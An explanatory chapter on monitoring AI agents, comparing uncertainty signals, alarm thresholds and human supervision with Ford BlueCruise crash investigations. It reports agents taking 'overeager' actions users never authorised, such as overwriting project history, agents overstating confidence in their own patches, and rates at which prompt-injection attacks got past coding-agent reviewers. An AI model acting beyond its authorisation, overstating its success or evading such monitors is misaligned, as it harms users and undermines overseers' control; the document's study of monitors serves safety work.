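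Training can also make the signal misleading. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) studies a small agent built on Qwen2.5-7B that plays text games, does simulated household tasks and shops on a simulated website. Before training, the spread of the token probabilities predicted success better than the agent's stated confidence did. Training narrowed the spread about sixfold, and the signal's AUROC fell below chance, to 0.40 on the text games and 0.43 on the shopping tasks, because the token probabilities were now most concentrated on steps of runs that failed. This signal, like a monitor's coverage, therefore needs to be retested whenever the model changes.

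### Stated confidence

The scaffold can also tell the model to state its confidence of success at each step as a number from 0 to 100. This works with closed models and uses only a few extra tokens. But the model generates the number as text, like the rest of its output, and the number is not guaranteed to match how often the agent succeeds.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test on long tasks in *Last Step Matters*. They gave five open-weight models, with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, a search engine and a page reader, and set them 646 hard research questions from three benchmarks. Each model attempted each question eight times, with up to 80 tool calls per attempt. The confidence the models stated at the last step predicted success with an average AUROC of 0.85. But it was poorly calibrated. Stated confidence averaged 77 percent halfway through and 65 percent at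 the end, while only 31 percent of the runs succeeded.

Stated confidence did much worse in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026). Three frontier models wrote patches for 100 software tasks. A second agent, running on the same model that wrote the patch, read each one and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate | AUROC |
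|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Li and colleagues' agents rated their own work after looking for evidence, and a research agent that has found a page confirming every detail of a question has good reason to be confident. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers could read files but not run the code, so they had to judge a patch by how plausible it looked. Li and colleagues also tested three models on command-line tasks, where the agents ran commands and saw the output, and the final AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.87. Stated confidence is probably informative mainly when the agent has had a chance to find out that it was wrong, though neither group tested this directly.

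Kaddour and colleagues also told the reviewing agents to look for bugs before giving an estimate. This improved calibration but more than doubled the cost, from $0.23 to $0.52 per patch. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad patches about equally, so it did little to distinguish them. Rescaling the original estimates with a simple formula reduced the calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 using the instruction. For Claude and Gemini, the estimates fell further on bad patches than on good ones, and AUROC rose to 0.64 and 0.57 respectively, but with only 100 tasks these gains could be due to chance.

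Developers can also train an agent to state its confidence more accurately. Hathidara rewarded each stated confidence *c* with 1 − (*c* − *Y*)², where *Y* is 1 if the whole attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the true chance of success is *p*, the expected reward is 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*c* − *p*)². This is highest when *c* equals *p*, so exaggerating lowers the agent's expected reward. When the agent trained on its own attempts at the household tasks, its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and its success rate did not fall.

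The agent had mostly learned which tasks it would fail, and it could predict this from the first step. It was much worse at distinguishing a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Such a signal can help a designer decide which tasks to hand to a person at the outset, but it's less useful for noticing that a particular run has gone wrong.

### Disagreement and semantic entropy

A designer can also run the model several times on the same input and see whether the answers agree. The simplest measure is the share of answers that differ from the most common one. A finer measure is entropy, which also takes account of how the minority answers are divided:

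H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*, and natural logarithms give the entropy in nats. Suppose a designer samples ten proposals for handling an old folder. Six delete it, three move it to an archive and one leaves it alone. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90 nats. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and ln 10, about 2.30, if all ten differed.

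The result depends on what counts as the same answer. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning before calculating entropy, so ten wordings of one idea count as agreement. For tool calls, it makes sense to group by effect, since two different commands can delete the same folder. The grouping usually needs a language model of its own, which adds some computation and some errors.

Li and colleagues compared these measures on two of their models, using eight complete runs of each task. The averages below cover the two models and three benchmarks.

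| Signal, measured at the end of the task | Runs needed | Average AUROC | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.84 | 0.74 to 0.92 |
| Semantic entropy from counts of answers | 8 | 0.82 | 0.78 to 0.84 |
| Share of answers outside the largest group | 8 | 0.80 | 0.71 to 0.86 |
| Perplexity | 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 to 0.85 |
| Semantic entropy weighted by token probabilities | 8 | 0.67 | 0.54 to 0.75 |

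On average, using eight runs was no better than using a single stated confidence score. However, entropy calculated from answer counts beat stated confidence for both models on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, and its results varied least across settings. Weighting the answers by token probability made semantic entropy worse.

An agent also cannot repeat a complete run that makes a lasting change, such as deleting a folder. A designer could instead sample eight proposals for the next tool call and execute none of them until the monitor has compared them. This would take much less computation and give a warning before the action. Li and colleagues' results cannot show how well it would work, because they come from finished runs. Agreement among samples also never rules out a shared mistake, since a model that has read a misleading file will often propose the same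 wrong action every time.

Using different models should reduce this problem, but perhaps not by much. In 87 percent of cases, Kaddour and colleagues' three models agreed before any work began on whether the task would succeed, but only 13 percent of those agreements were correct because the models wrongly predicted success. With the bug-hunting instruction, the models agreed in only 44 percent of cases, and 38 percent of those agreements were correct. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that an action is safe, though disagreement is a reason to look more closely.

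### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input and estimates, for example, whether the model represents a statement as true. Once trained, it adds very little computation. But training it requires labeled examples and access to the model's internals, which outside customers of a closed model don't have.

Internal signals are attractive because a model's activations can contain information that never reaches its text. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that beliefs read from the activations of open-weight models can be substantially more accurate than the models' stated beliefs. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reviews similar evidence but warns that these signals may change with the instructions. The model's representations of truth, intention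 and instruction-following overlap, so a probe trained to detect one may partly detect another.

Long tasks make this harder. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) points out that an agent may settle on a wrong plan gradually, over many steps, and that the history leading up to it differs in every run. A probe trained on single questions may therefore fail on step 40 of a task. The studies described here report no probe result comparable to the 0.85 for stated confidence, so for now a probe is better used to supplement other signals than to replace them.

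### Compounding errors and early warnings

For a monitor, when a signal becomes informative matters as much as how accurate it is. Li and colleagues' figure of 0.85 is for the last step of a run. Halfway through, no signal averaged more than 0.60, and 90 percent of the way through, none reached 0.70. Combining five signals with a trained classifier did not help.

One might expect early errors to decide the outcome of a long task, because the chance that every step is right falls as the task gets longer. If each step is right with probability 0.98, then 50 steps are all right with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) names compounding errors as one reason why methods designed for single answers do not suit agents.

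The calculation assumes that every step has to be right, that the agent never repairs an error, and that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. These assumptions greatly affect the result. An agent that notices and repairs half its errors has an effective success rate of 0.99 per step and completes 50 steps 61 percent of the time. Or suppose the agent makes no errors on half its tasks and gets each step right with probability 0.96 on the other half. Its average success rate per step is still 0.98, but it completes 56 percent of its tasks, most of them in the error-free half.

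Research agents often recover from bad steps. Li and colleagues searched the runs for phrases such as "let me try a different approach" and found at least one change of direction in 87 percent of the runs on BrowseComp, a web-research benchmark, and an average of 8.5 per run. Low confidence at step 10 may refer to a line of search that the agent drops at step 12. Confidence had almost no correlation with the final result before the last change of direction, but the correlation rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 over the five steps after it.

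An agent that changes files cannot abandon a bad step so easily, which may explain why confidence was informative earlier in the command-line tasks. Halfway through those tasks, its AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.78. Kaddour and colleagues found confidence much less informative in their own coding runs. The average estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 58 percent at the one-quarter point to 17 percent at the three-quarter point, but it fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. Designers should therefore measure early signals on their own agent's tasks before relying on them.

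Anyone choosing an uncertainty signal should also check that it measures more than the length of the run. If a monitor multiplies together the agent's confidence at each step, the product falls as the run gets longer, whatever happens in it. Run length alone can predict failure well. In Hathidara's recorded runs, a formula that used only the step number and the length of the output reached an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86, which was better than the trained agent's stated confidence in two of the three environments. After Hathidara removed the part of the confidence that step number and output length explained, the rest still had AUROCs of 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, so the agent's confidence contained some information of its own.

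For a research agent, a confidence signal at the final answer is good enough. The scaffold can restart the agent if confidence is low, and Li and colleagues found that this gave more correct answers for the same number of steps than interrupting the agent midway. For an agent that deletes records or sends payments, a signal at the end comes too late to prevent any damage. Its designer needs a signal about the next action, especially about the facts that make the action safe.

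### Keeping a history of what the agent believes

An agent can discard earlier evidence about a fact, much as Uber's software discarded the pedestrian's past positions. Suppose an agent must work out whether a database is live or a test copy before clearing it out. Most databases it meets are copies, so it starts with odds of 1 to 4 that this one is live, a probability of 0.20. It then finds five clues. Each has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the clue is if the database is live than if it is a copy. Multiplying the current odds by a clue's ratio gives the new odds.

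| Clue | Likelihood ratio | Probability of live, keeping the history | Probability of live, from this clue alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer records look real | 3 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| The server's name contains "stage" | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Some orders have today's date | 3 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Nobody has scheduled a backup | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| The database is as large as the live one | 3 | 0.63 | 0.43 |

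An agent that uses the history ends with odds of ¼ × 3 × 0.5 × 3 × 0.5 × 3 = 1.69, a probability of 0.63. An agent that starts again from 1 to 4 at each clue never goes above 0.43, however many clues it finds. Its low values are more dangerous than its high ones. Suppose an agent may delete data only when the probability that the data is live is below 0.15. An agent that used only the latest clue would get permission after the second and fourth clues, while one that used the history would never get it.

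A monitor can track the agent's running probability or the instability of that probability, meaning how much it moves from clue to clue. Starting from 0.20, the squared changes add up to 0.24 for the agent that keeps its history and 0.46 for the one that does not, so instability can reveal that an agent is forgetting. But the probability also swings for the agent that keeps its history, because the clues conflict, and in that case the right response is to find a better clue or ask the owner. A monitor that tracks only instability cannot distinguish forgetting from conflicting clues.

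One way to separate them is to compare how much an agent's beliefs move with how much its uncertainty falls. If the agent updates correctly, the two should be equal on average over many runs. Any excess movement means that it is over-reacting. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies this test to models that choose a series of laboratory experiments, and finds that their beliefs move more than the evidence warrants. The models' stated beliefs agreed well with those implied by their choices, which is encouraging for monitors that rely on asking models what they believe.

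The models in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* had a partly different fault. As a game went on, their beliefs became less coherent and they responded too little to new evidence. They also gave too much weight to the first and latest observations. The direction of the error evidently depends on the model and the task, so a designer cannot correct for it with one fixed adjustment.

*I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of whether instability predicts failure, though it measured instability in token probabilities instead of beliefs. At each position in an answer, it added the entropy of the model's token probabilities to the size of their shift from the previous position. The peak of this sum predicted wrong answers to school mathematics problems with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.74. Early peaks often came before a successful correction,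 while late peaks more often came before a failure. The study covered only small models answering single questions, but if the same pattern holds for agents, a monitor should give more weight to a belief that flips just before a delete command than to one that flipped 20 steps earlier.

A designer can also take the bookkeeping away from the model. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, keep the probabilities in a separate program and show the model only the current values, without the raw log of past actions and observations. The program works in two steps. It first allows for the possibility that the hidden state has changed since the last observation:

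b̄(s′) = Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

Here b(s) is the current probability of state *s*, and T is the chance that action *a* turns *s* into *s′*. The program then multiplies each b̄(s′) by the probability of the new observation in that state and rescales the results to add to 1. For a database whose status cannot change, this is the same as multiplying the odds. Like Uber's software, the program discards the record, but only after extracting everything relevant to the question.

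Chattopadhayay and Halder report that their method gave better results, calibration and consistency than six others on two tests: a simulated network attack and a standard puzzle in which the agent must infer from unreliable sounds which of two doors hides a tiger. In both, the program starts with a correct table of how probable each observation is in each state. Nobody has such a table for databases, so a designer would have to guess the ratios, as with the 3 and 0.5 above, and then check them against experience.

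Even with good ratios, the method can go wrong. If the three clues in favour of "live" all appear because somebody copied the live database this morning, they should count as one clue. The correct odds are then ¼ × 3 × 0.5 × 0.5, a probability of 0.16 instead of 0.63. Old clues also become misleading if the agent switches to another server and keeps adding to the same total. The worst error is one that is both confident and stable. If a configuration file wrongly labels the live database as a test copy, the agent may put the probability of "live" at 1 percent and keep it there throughout the task. The instability signal then gives no warning, much as Tesla's detection software gave none in some of the crashes.

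No published study appears to have tested whether instability in an agent's belief about a key fact predicts a harmful action. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) comes closest to testing an explicit record of an agent's beliefs. Agents with a record of who was probably on which side won more often when they played for the good side. The paper leaves open whether the record's content caused the improvement, and recommends the record mainly as a way to audit decisions.

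A developer could run the missing experiment without much difficulty by giving an agent several hundred tasks in a sandbox, some with live data and some with copies, and having it state the probability that the data is live before every tool call. The developer could then compare how well the latest probability, its change over the run and the number of steps taken predict a wrongful deletion. If the change in probability adds no predictive value to the other two, the developer can monitor only the latest probability.

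## Setting alarm thresholds between misses and false alarms

A monitor acts on an uncertainty signal when the signal crosses a threshold that someone has chosen. For a given signal, lowering the threshold reduces misses, where the monitor does not fire at a real hazard, but increases false alarms, where it fires without one. Raising the threshold has the opposite effect. Ford made this tradeoff when it designed BlueCruise, and the NTSB learned where the company had set its thresholds, and why, while investigating two fatal crashes in 2024.

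### The BlueCruise crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia

At 9:48 p.m. on February 24, 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph hit a Honda CR-V stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, killing the Honda's driver. The NTSB could not establish why the Honda had stopped, though its driver had drunk a lot. The road was straight and lit, so the Honda was in view for about 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed, and another driver had already changed lanes to avoid it. The Ford's driver was looking mostly at the navigation screen, and neither he nor the car braked or steered to avoid the Honda.

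Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E was travelling at 72.4 mph through a work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, where the limit was 45 mph. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Mach-E hit the Elantra, again without braking, and both other drivers died. The Mach-E's driver had been drinking and was probably using a phone.

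Both Fords were in hands-free mode, and the NTSB attributed both crashes mainly to the drivers. But each car also had several systems that could have warned the driver or slowed the car, each with its own standard of evidence.

| System | What it does | What it needed before responding to a stationary vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Slows the car to keep its distance from traffic ahead | A speed below 65 mph, and sensor data confirming a hazard |
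| Forward collision warning | Shows a visual alert and sounds a chime | Less certainty than emergency braking |
| Automatic emergency braking (AEB) | Brakes if the driver does not respond adequately | The highest confidence, 5 on a scale from 0 to 5, from camera and radar data combined |

The cruise control treated a vehicle as stationary if its sensors had never detected that vehicle moving. Above 65 mph, the cruise control would not slow for stationary vehicles, even ones the sensors detected. The owner's manual did not mention this rule.

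The Philadelphia car recorded what its combined sensors registered in the last two seconds before impact. At 2.0 and 1.8 seconds, they registered a moving vehicle off to the right, probably a car that had just swerved around the Elantra. From 1.6 to 0.6 seconds, they registered no vehicle, although a camera image from the one-second mark shows the Elantra about 100 feet ahead. At 0.4 seconds, they registered a stationary vehicle 49 feet away, with a confidence of 0. The system requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late for any driver to respond, and never requested braking.

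In the Philadelphia crash, a braking threshold of 1 would have given the same result as Ford's threshold of 5, because the confidence was 0 right up to the impact. Even full braking from 0.4 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed by less than 10 mph. The system's more serious failure was registering the Elantra so late.

A different threshold may have caused that delay. The camera software had not identified a threat, so the NTSB thinks the detection at 0.4 seconds probably came from radar alone. Radar also picks up bridges and other fixed structures, so manufacturers may delay or withhold emergency braking when only radar has detected a stationary object. We cannot tell from the recording whether such a filter filtered out the Elantra between 1.6 and 0.6 seconds. Lowering the last threshold in a system does not recover what earlier filters removed, so anyone tuning it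 needs to know what those filters remove.

### What false braking costs

Ford gave the NTSB a reasonable argument for its 65 mph rule. At higher speeds, a car has to identify objects from farther away, where its sensors are less reliable and more likely to pick out the wrong target. Sudden braking for a sign or an overpass also endangers the traffic behind.

The argument is stronger because highway drivers rarely meet a stopped car. To use invented figures, suppose a car passes 10,000 signs, bridges and barriers for every vehicle stopped in its lane, and its radar mistakes 1 in 100 of those objects for an obstacle in its lane. The car would brake unnecessarily 100 times for every stopped vehicle it met. Some drivers would presumably switch off the emergency braking and lose its protection in the cases it handles well. Ford allowed drivers to switch it off for the rest of a trip while BlueCruise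 kept working.

Public complaints indicate that false emergency braking can hurt people. When NHTSA upgraded an investigation of Honda's CR-V and Accord in 2024, it had received 1,294 complaints of needless emergency braking, including 31 that alleged a crash and 50 that alleged an injury. Reports from all sources totaled 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents among about 3 million vehicles (Carrier Management, 2024). A second investigation, of about 295,000 Honda Insights and Passports, lists three crashes and eight injuries (NHTSA, 2025). Both reached engineering analysis, the stage required before the agency can demand a recall, but neither appears to have led to one. Owners' complaints are allegations, and Honda suggested that some customers may not have understood the system's limits.

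Tesla's "phantom braking" turned out to be much less harmful. In February 2022, NHTSA began investigating reports that Tesla's cruise control and driver-assistance features slowed the car for no reason. When it closed the case in June 2026, it had counted reports about roughly 25,900 of 695,000 cars and had identified no collisions or injuries (NHTSA, 2026). In a typical complaint, the car lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, until the driver pressed the accelerator. Tesla had changed the software in early 2022, and the agency received only three reports in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the case because of the "low demonstrated hazard", but noted that this was not a finding that no defect existed.

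The two carmakers' cases probably differ because Honda's involved emergency braking, while Tesla's involved the milder slowing of cruise control, which NHTSA distinguished from emergency braking. This evidence supports Ford's caution about emergency braking more than its decision that cruise control should do nothing at all above 65 mph. The evidence is not conclusive, because Tesla's drivers were evidently alert enough to override the car, and a Ford might have slowed more sharply than the Teslas did.

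Ford's rule also applied at the speeds where a miss does the most damage. A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so it has a third more at 75 mph than at 65. As Ford argued, false detections become more common at high speed, but crashes also become more severe, and a fixed cut-off reflects only the false detections. Emergency braking still worked above 65 mph, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake in conditions like these. The driver was therefore the only dependable protection on a fast road at night. NHTSA has been investigating BlueCruise since April 2024, and its engineering analysis lists four crashes and three deaths.

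### What late braking is worth

A monitor that raises an alarm too late to prevent an accident can still make it much less severe. A new federal standard will require most new cars from September 2029 to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph. The NTSB calculated that a car braking at 1 g from 62 mph has to start at least 146 feet away to do this. If the San Antonio Ford had started braking from 74 mph at the same distance, the NTSB found, it would have hit the Honda at about 39 mph.

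Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so that figure is easy to check. A car braking from 74 mph over the distance needed to stop from 62 mph will still be going about √(74² − 62²), or 40 mph.

Braking before impact can reduce injury risk much more than it reduces speed. The NTSB cites a study of American crash data in which the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision was about 76 percent at an impact speed of 74 mph and under 1 percent at 39 mph. Braking about 1.3 seconds before impact could therefore have removed nearly all of that risk, even though the collision would still have happened. Uber designed its system in Tempe not to brake hard just to soften an impact, so the system could not provide this benefit.

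The figures apply to people inside a car. In Philadelphia, one victim was standing in the road and the other was getting out of his car, so a slower impact would have protected them less. The new standard also does not specify how much a car must slow down when it starts above 62 mph, so the NTSB calls the benefit at those speeds speculative.

The equivalent for an agent is stopping a harmful sequence of actions partway through. If an agent has deleted 100 of 5,000 files when the monitor raises an alarm, stopping it saves the other 4,900. But some harms are complete after one step, such as posting a password on a public site, and stopping the agent afterward does not undo them.

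### When to intervene

A designer can calculate the threshold from the costs of the two errors. Let *p* be the probability that an action is harmful, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Intervening wastes *F* if the action was harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. Letting the action proceed costs *M* if it was harmful, so its expected cost is *pM*. Intervening is cheaper when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to:

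p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should intervene whenever the probability of harm is above 1 percent. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. By the same reasoning, a 90 percent threshold makes sense only if a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss.

*M* should include only the harm that intervening would prevent. If braking can no longer avoid the crash but would reduce the risk of serious injury from 76 percent to 1 percent, *M* is that 75-percentage-point reduction. If the agent has already deleted the files and no copy exists, *M* is zero, and an alarm only helps with the investigation.

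A rough calculation for emergency braking applies the rule to Ford's argument. Of 1,294 complaints to NHTSA about CR-Vs and Accords, 50, or 3.9 percent, alleged an injury. If needless braking has the same chance of injuring someone, the threshold is 3.9 ÷ (3.9 + 75), or about 5 percent. This threshold is probably too high, because people are more likely to complain after an injury and because the calculation counts a bruise as equal to a serious injury. Yet in the invented example above, 100 of every 101 radar alarms were false, so the probability of a real obstacle was only about 1 percent. Not braking on radar alone could therefore be correct even with a threshold far below certainty. Better evidence would have helped the Ford more than a lower threshold, since a second sensor that confirmed the obstacle could have raised the probability well above 5 percent.

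The rule needs a real probability, but many monitors produce only a score, such as Ford's confidence scale from 0 to 5. Nobody outside the company can calculate the relative weight of misses and false alarms that Ford's threshold implies without knowing how often a detection at level 3 or 4 turns out to be a real vehicle. A model's stated confidence has the same problem until the designer rescales it to match how often the model is right.

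### Rare harm and frequent alarms

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 tool calls, of which 10 are harmful. Its monitor catches 90 percent of the harmful calls and wrongly flags 2 percent of the harmless ones. The monitor therefore catches 9 harmful calls, misses one, and raises about 200 false alarms (0.02 × 9,990). Only 9 of the roughly 209 alarms, or 4.3 percent, are real.

An alarm from a monitor with a 90 percent catch rate and a 2 percent false-alarm rate raises the probability of harm from 0.1 percent to 4.3 percent. Most alarms are still false because there are 999 harmless calls for every harmful one, so even a small error rate on the harmless calls produces more alarms than the harmful calls do.

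The value of such a monitor depends on what happens after an alarm. Suppose each harmful call would take a day's work, 480 minutes, to fix. If a person spends a minute reviewing each flagged call, the false alarms waste 200 minutes and the true ones save 9 × 480, or 4,320. If each alarm instead ends the session and throws away an hour of the agent's work, the false alarms waste 12,000 minutes and the monitor does more harm than good. The rule gives the same answers, because the 4.3 percent chance that a flagged call is harmful is above the threshold for a one-minute review (1 ÷ 481, or 0.2 percent) but below the threshold for ending the session (60 ÷ 540, or 11 percent).

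The calculation assumes that the reviewer judges the two-hundredth alarm as carefully as the first, but people who see mostly false alarms tend to become less careful.

### Why graded responses allow a lower first threshold

If a monitor has only one response and that response is drastic, its threshold has to be high, so it does nothing about weaker signs of trouble. A designer can avoid this by giving the monitor several responses and calculating a threshold for each. The table uses the same 480-minute harm and assumes that each response would prevent it.

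| Response | Cost if the call was harmless | Respond when the probability of harm is above |
|---|---|---|
| Send the call to a slower, more careful model | 0.1 minutes | 0.02% |
| Hold the call for a person to review | 1 minute | 0.2% |
| End the session | 60 minutes | 11% |

The mildest response, a check by the careful model, is worthwhile at less than 1/500 of the probability needed to justify the strongest. If the model finds nothing wrong, the probability falls and the agent continues. If it finds a problem, the probability may rise enough to justify a stronger response.

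These thresholds assume that each response works. If the careful model recognised only half of the harmful calls, it would prevent 240 minutes of harm on average, and its threshold would double to 0.04 percent. A response also has to come early enough to prevent harm, and a first response has to leave time for the next one. Ford was right to require less certainty for a warning than for emergency braking, but a warning works only if the driver has time to look up and brake. In Philadelphia, the system did not request a warning until the last 0.2 seconds before the crash.

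Cars can already respond to an uncertain detection with something milder than emergency braking. Ford's cruise control could have slowed gently for a possible stationary object instead of ignoring it. This would have shortened a later emergency stop and given the driver a reason to look up. Nobody has published a test of this in a Mach-E. Tesla's phantom-braking record suggests that the false alarms would be acceptably safe, though many drivers would find them annoying.

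### Error rates of classifiers that screen tool calls

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports the most detailed public error rates for an agent's monitor, a classifier added to the coding agent Claude Code. By default, Claude Code asked the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. In auto mode, fixed rules allow read-only calls and edits inside the user's project. The classifier, a language model, checks the remaining calls against the user's messages and blocks those that look dangerous or that the user did not authorise.

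The check has two stages. In the first, the model answers yes or no in a single token, under an instruction to block if in doubt. The second stage uses more compute and runs only on the few calls flagged by the first. In it, the model reasons about the call before deciding whether to block it.

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It measured misses on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere.

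| | False alarms, real calls | Misses, overeager actions | Misses, artificial data theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only clear calls that the first has flagged, so it reduces false alarms but not misses. Testing the trade against the rule requires knowing how common harmful calls are, which Anthropic does not report. If one in 1,000 calls is harmful, as in the example above, 10,000 calls give these results.

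| | False alarms | Harmful calls caught, out of 10 | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 849 | 9.3 | 1% |
| Both stages | 40 | 8.3 | 17% |

Adding the second stage removes about 809 false alarms and lets through about one more harmful call. This is worthwhile if a harmful call does less damage than roughly 780 false alarms. After a false alarm, the agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way to do the task. If this takes a minute, the break-even point is about 13 hours of lost work. The second stage should therefore be able to override the first stage's block on an action that would take a day's work to repair, but not on one that could wipe out a month's work. If harmful calls are ten times rarer, the break-even point is ten times higher.

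A single threshold for all tool calls is therefore unlikely to be best, and Claude Code has since moved toward using different ones. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending a user's code or secrets to an outside service. The threshold is in effect near zero for these actions, because nobody can undo the harm. A user who wants to take one of them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

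The exemption for edits inside a project resembles Ford's 65 mph rule, since both switch off a check for a class of cases to avoid unnecessary interventions. The exemption for edits is easier to defend because programmers normally keep earlier versions of their files, so they can find and reverse a bad edit. Ford, by contrast, exempted the speeds at which a miss is most likely to kill.

Making each false alarm less disruptive would ordinarily justify a lower threshold. Anthropic did not keep the first stage's 8.5 percent rate partly because false alarms accumulate. Auto mode hands over to a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. False alarms alone would reach the 20-block limit after about 235 screened calls at 8.5 percent, and after about 5,000 at 0.4 percent. With the first stage alone, a long task would soon reach the limit, and the user would be back to approving calls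 by hand.

With only 52 actions behind the 17 percent miss rate, the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 percent. The causes of the misses are more informative. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Making the classifier more sensitive to dangerous commands would do little about this error, since it had already detected the danger.

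Better information can reduce misses without changing the threshold. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public, and the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the revised classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught.

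In a separate experiment, Anthropic replaced one permission request in each of 1,053 coding sessions with a clearly dangerous command. Auto mode blocked 89 percent of these commands, while the paid testers who saw them refused 13.6 percent. This is strong evidence against relying on routine human approval. But a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent on this test, and the article gives no false-alarm rate for the revised classifier, so readers cannot tell whether its threshold is well chosen.

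Less is known about other companies' monitors. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack coding agents with prompt injections. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19 percent of the attacks succeeded when the agent ran without a reviewer and 5.8 percent when OpenAI's "Auto-review" checked its actions. Auto-review therefore reduced successful attacks by about 69 percent, although OpenAI has since released a new version. None of the attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09 percent did with the safeguards off, so we can learn almost nothing about the classifier from this result.

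A harder test of auto mode gave much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an experiment with 128 versions of four routine operations tasks, such as deleting old branches or cancelling a job. The researchers varied how precisely the request named its target, how many things the action could affect and how risky the setting was. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked (81 percent) and blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable actions (20 percent).

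The 17 percent came from a different set of actions, so these figures do not contradict it. Some of the missed actions never reached the classifier because the fixed rules had already allowed them. But among the actions that did reach it, the miss rate was still 70 percent, meaning the classifier blocked only about 30 percent of the unauthorised actions. It also blocked 32 percent of the acceptable ones, so a block did not indicate whether the user had authorised the action. A language model assigned most of the labels and people checked them, but the labels for deliberately vague requests are open to dispute.

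When a monitor performs like this, making it block more or less often won't fix it, because the change would affect both kinds of action about equally. The agent needs a more precise request. In the branch example, it could list the branches it plans to delete and ask the user to confirm them. This takes a few seconds and establishes whether the user wants those branches deleted, which the classifier could only estimate.

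## Keeping human supervisors attentive and asking them for help

Asking a user to confirm a list of branches helps only if the user reads the list. People who supervise machines usually have one of two jobs. A driver using partial automation has to watch the road continuously and notice trouble without a prompt. A remote assistant for driverless cars waits for a car to send a question and then has to answer it correctly. The user of a language-model agent may do the first job, by watching the agent work and interrupting it, or the second, by approving its actions one at a time.

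### Ford's driver monitoring system

A driver monitoring system (DMS) uses a camera or other sensor to judge whether the driver is attentive. In the two Fords that crashed in San Antonio and Philadelphia, a camera on top of the steering column tracked the driver's eyes and head while BlueCruise was on. The software assigned each gaze to a zone, such as the windshield, the central touchscreen or a side window, and counted only gazes at the windshield as attentive. If the driver looked elsewhere for 5 seconds straight, it showed a warning and usually sounded a chime. If the driver still did not look back at the windshield, the alerts became more urgent, and eventually the car braked to about 6 mph or to a stop.

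Any look at the windshield lasting at least 0.2 seconds reset the 5-second timer. A driver could therefore look down for 4.9 seconds, look up for 0.2 and repeat this for an hour without receiving an alert, despite looking away 96 percent of the time.

The driver in San Antonio did something similar with shorter glances. According to the NTSB, he spent the last 5 seconds alternating between the touchscreen (1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds) and the road (0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, or 1 second in total). (Another chapter of the same report puts the total at no more than 0.4 seconds, but that is the length of his longest single look at the road.) The software rated him attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. Each look at the screen was shorter than 2 seconds, the longest that NHTSA's guidelines for in-car devices recommend, so only the whole pattern shows that he was not watching the road.

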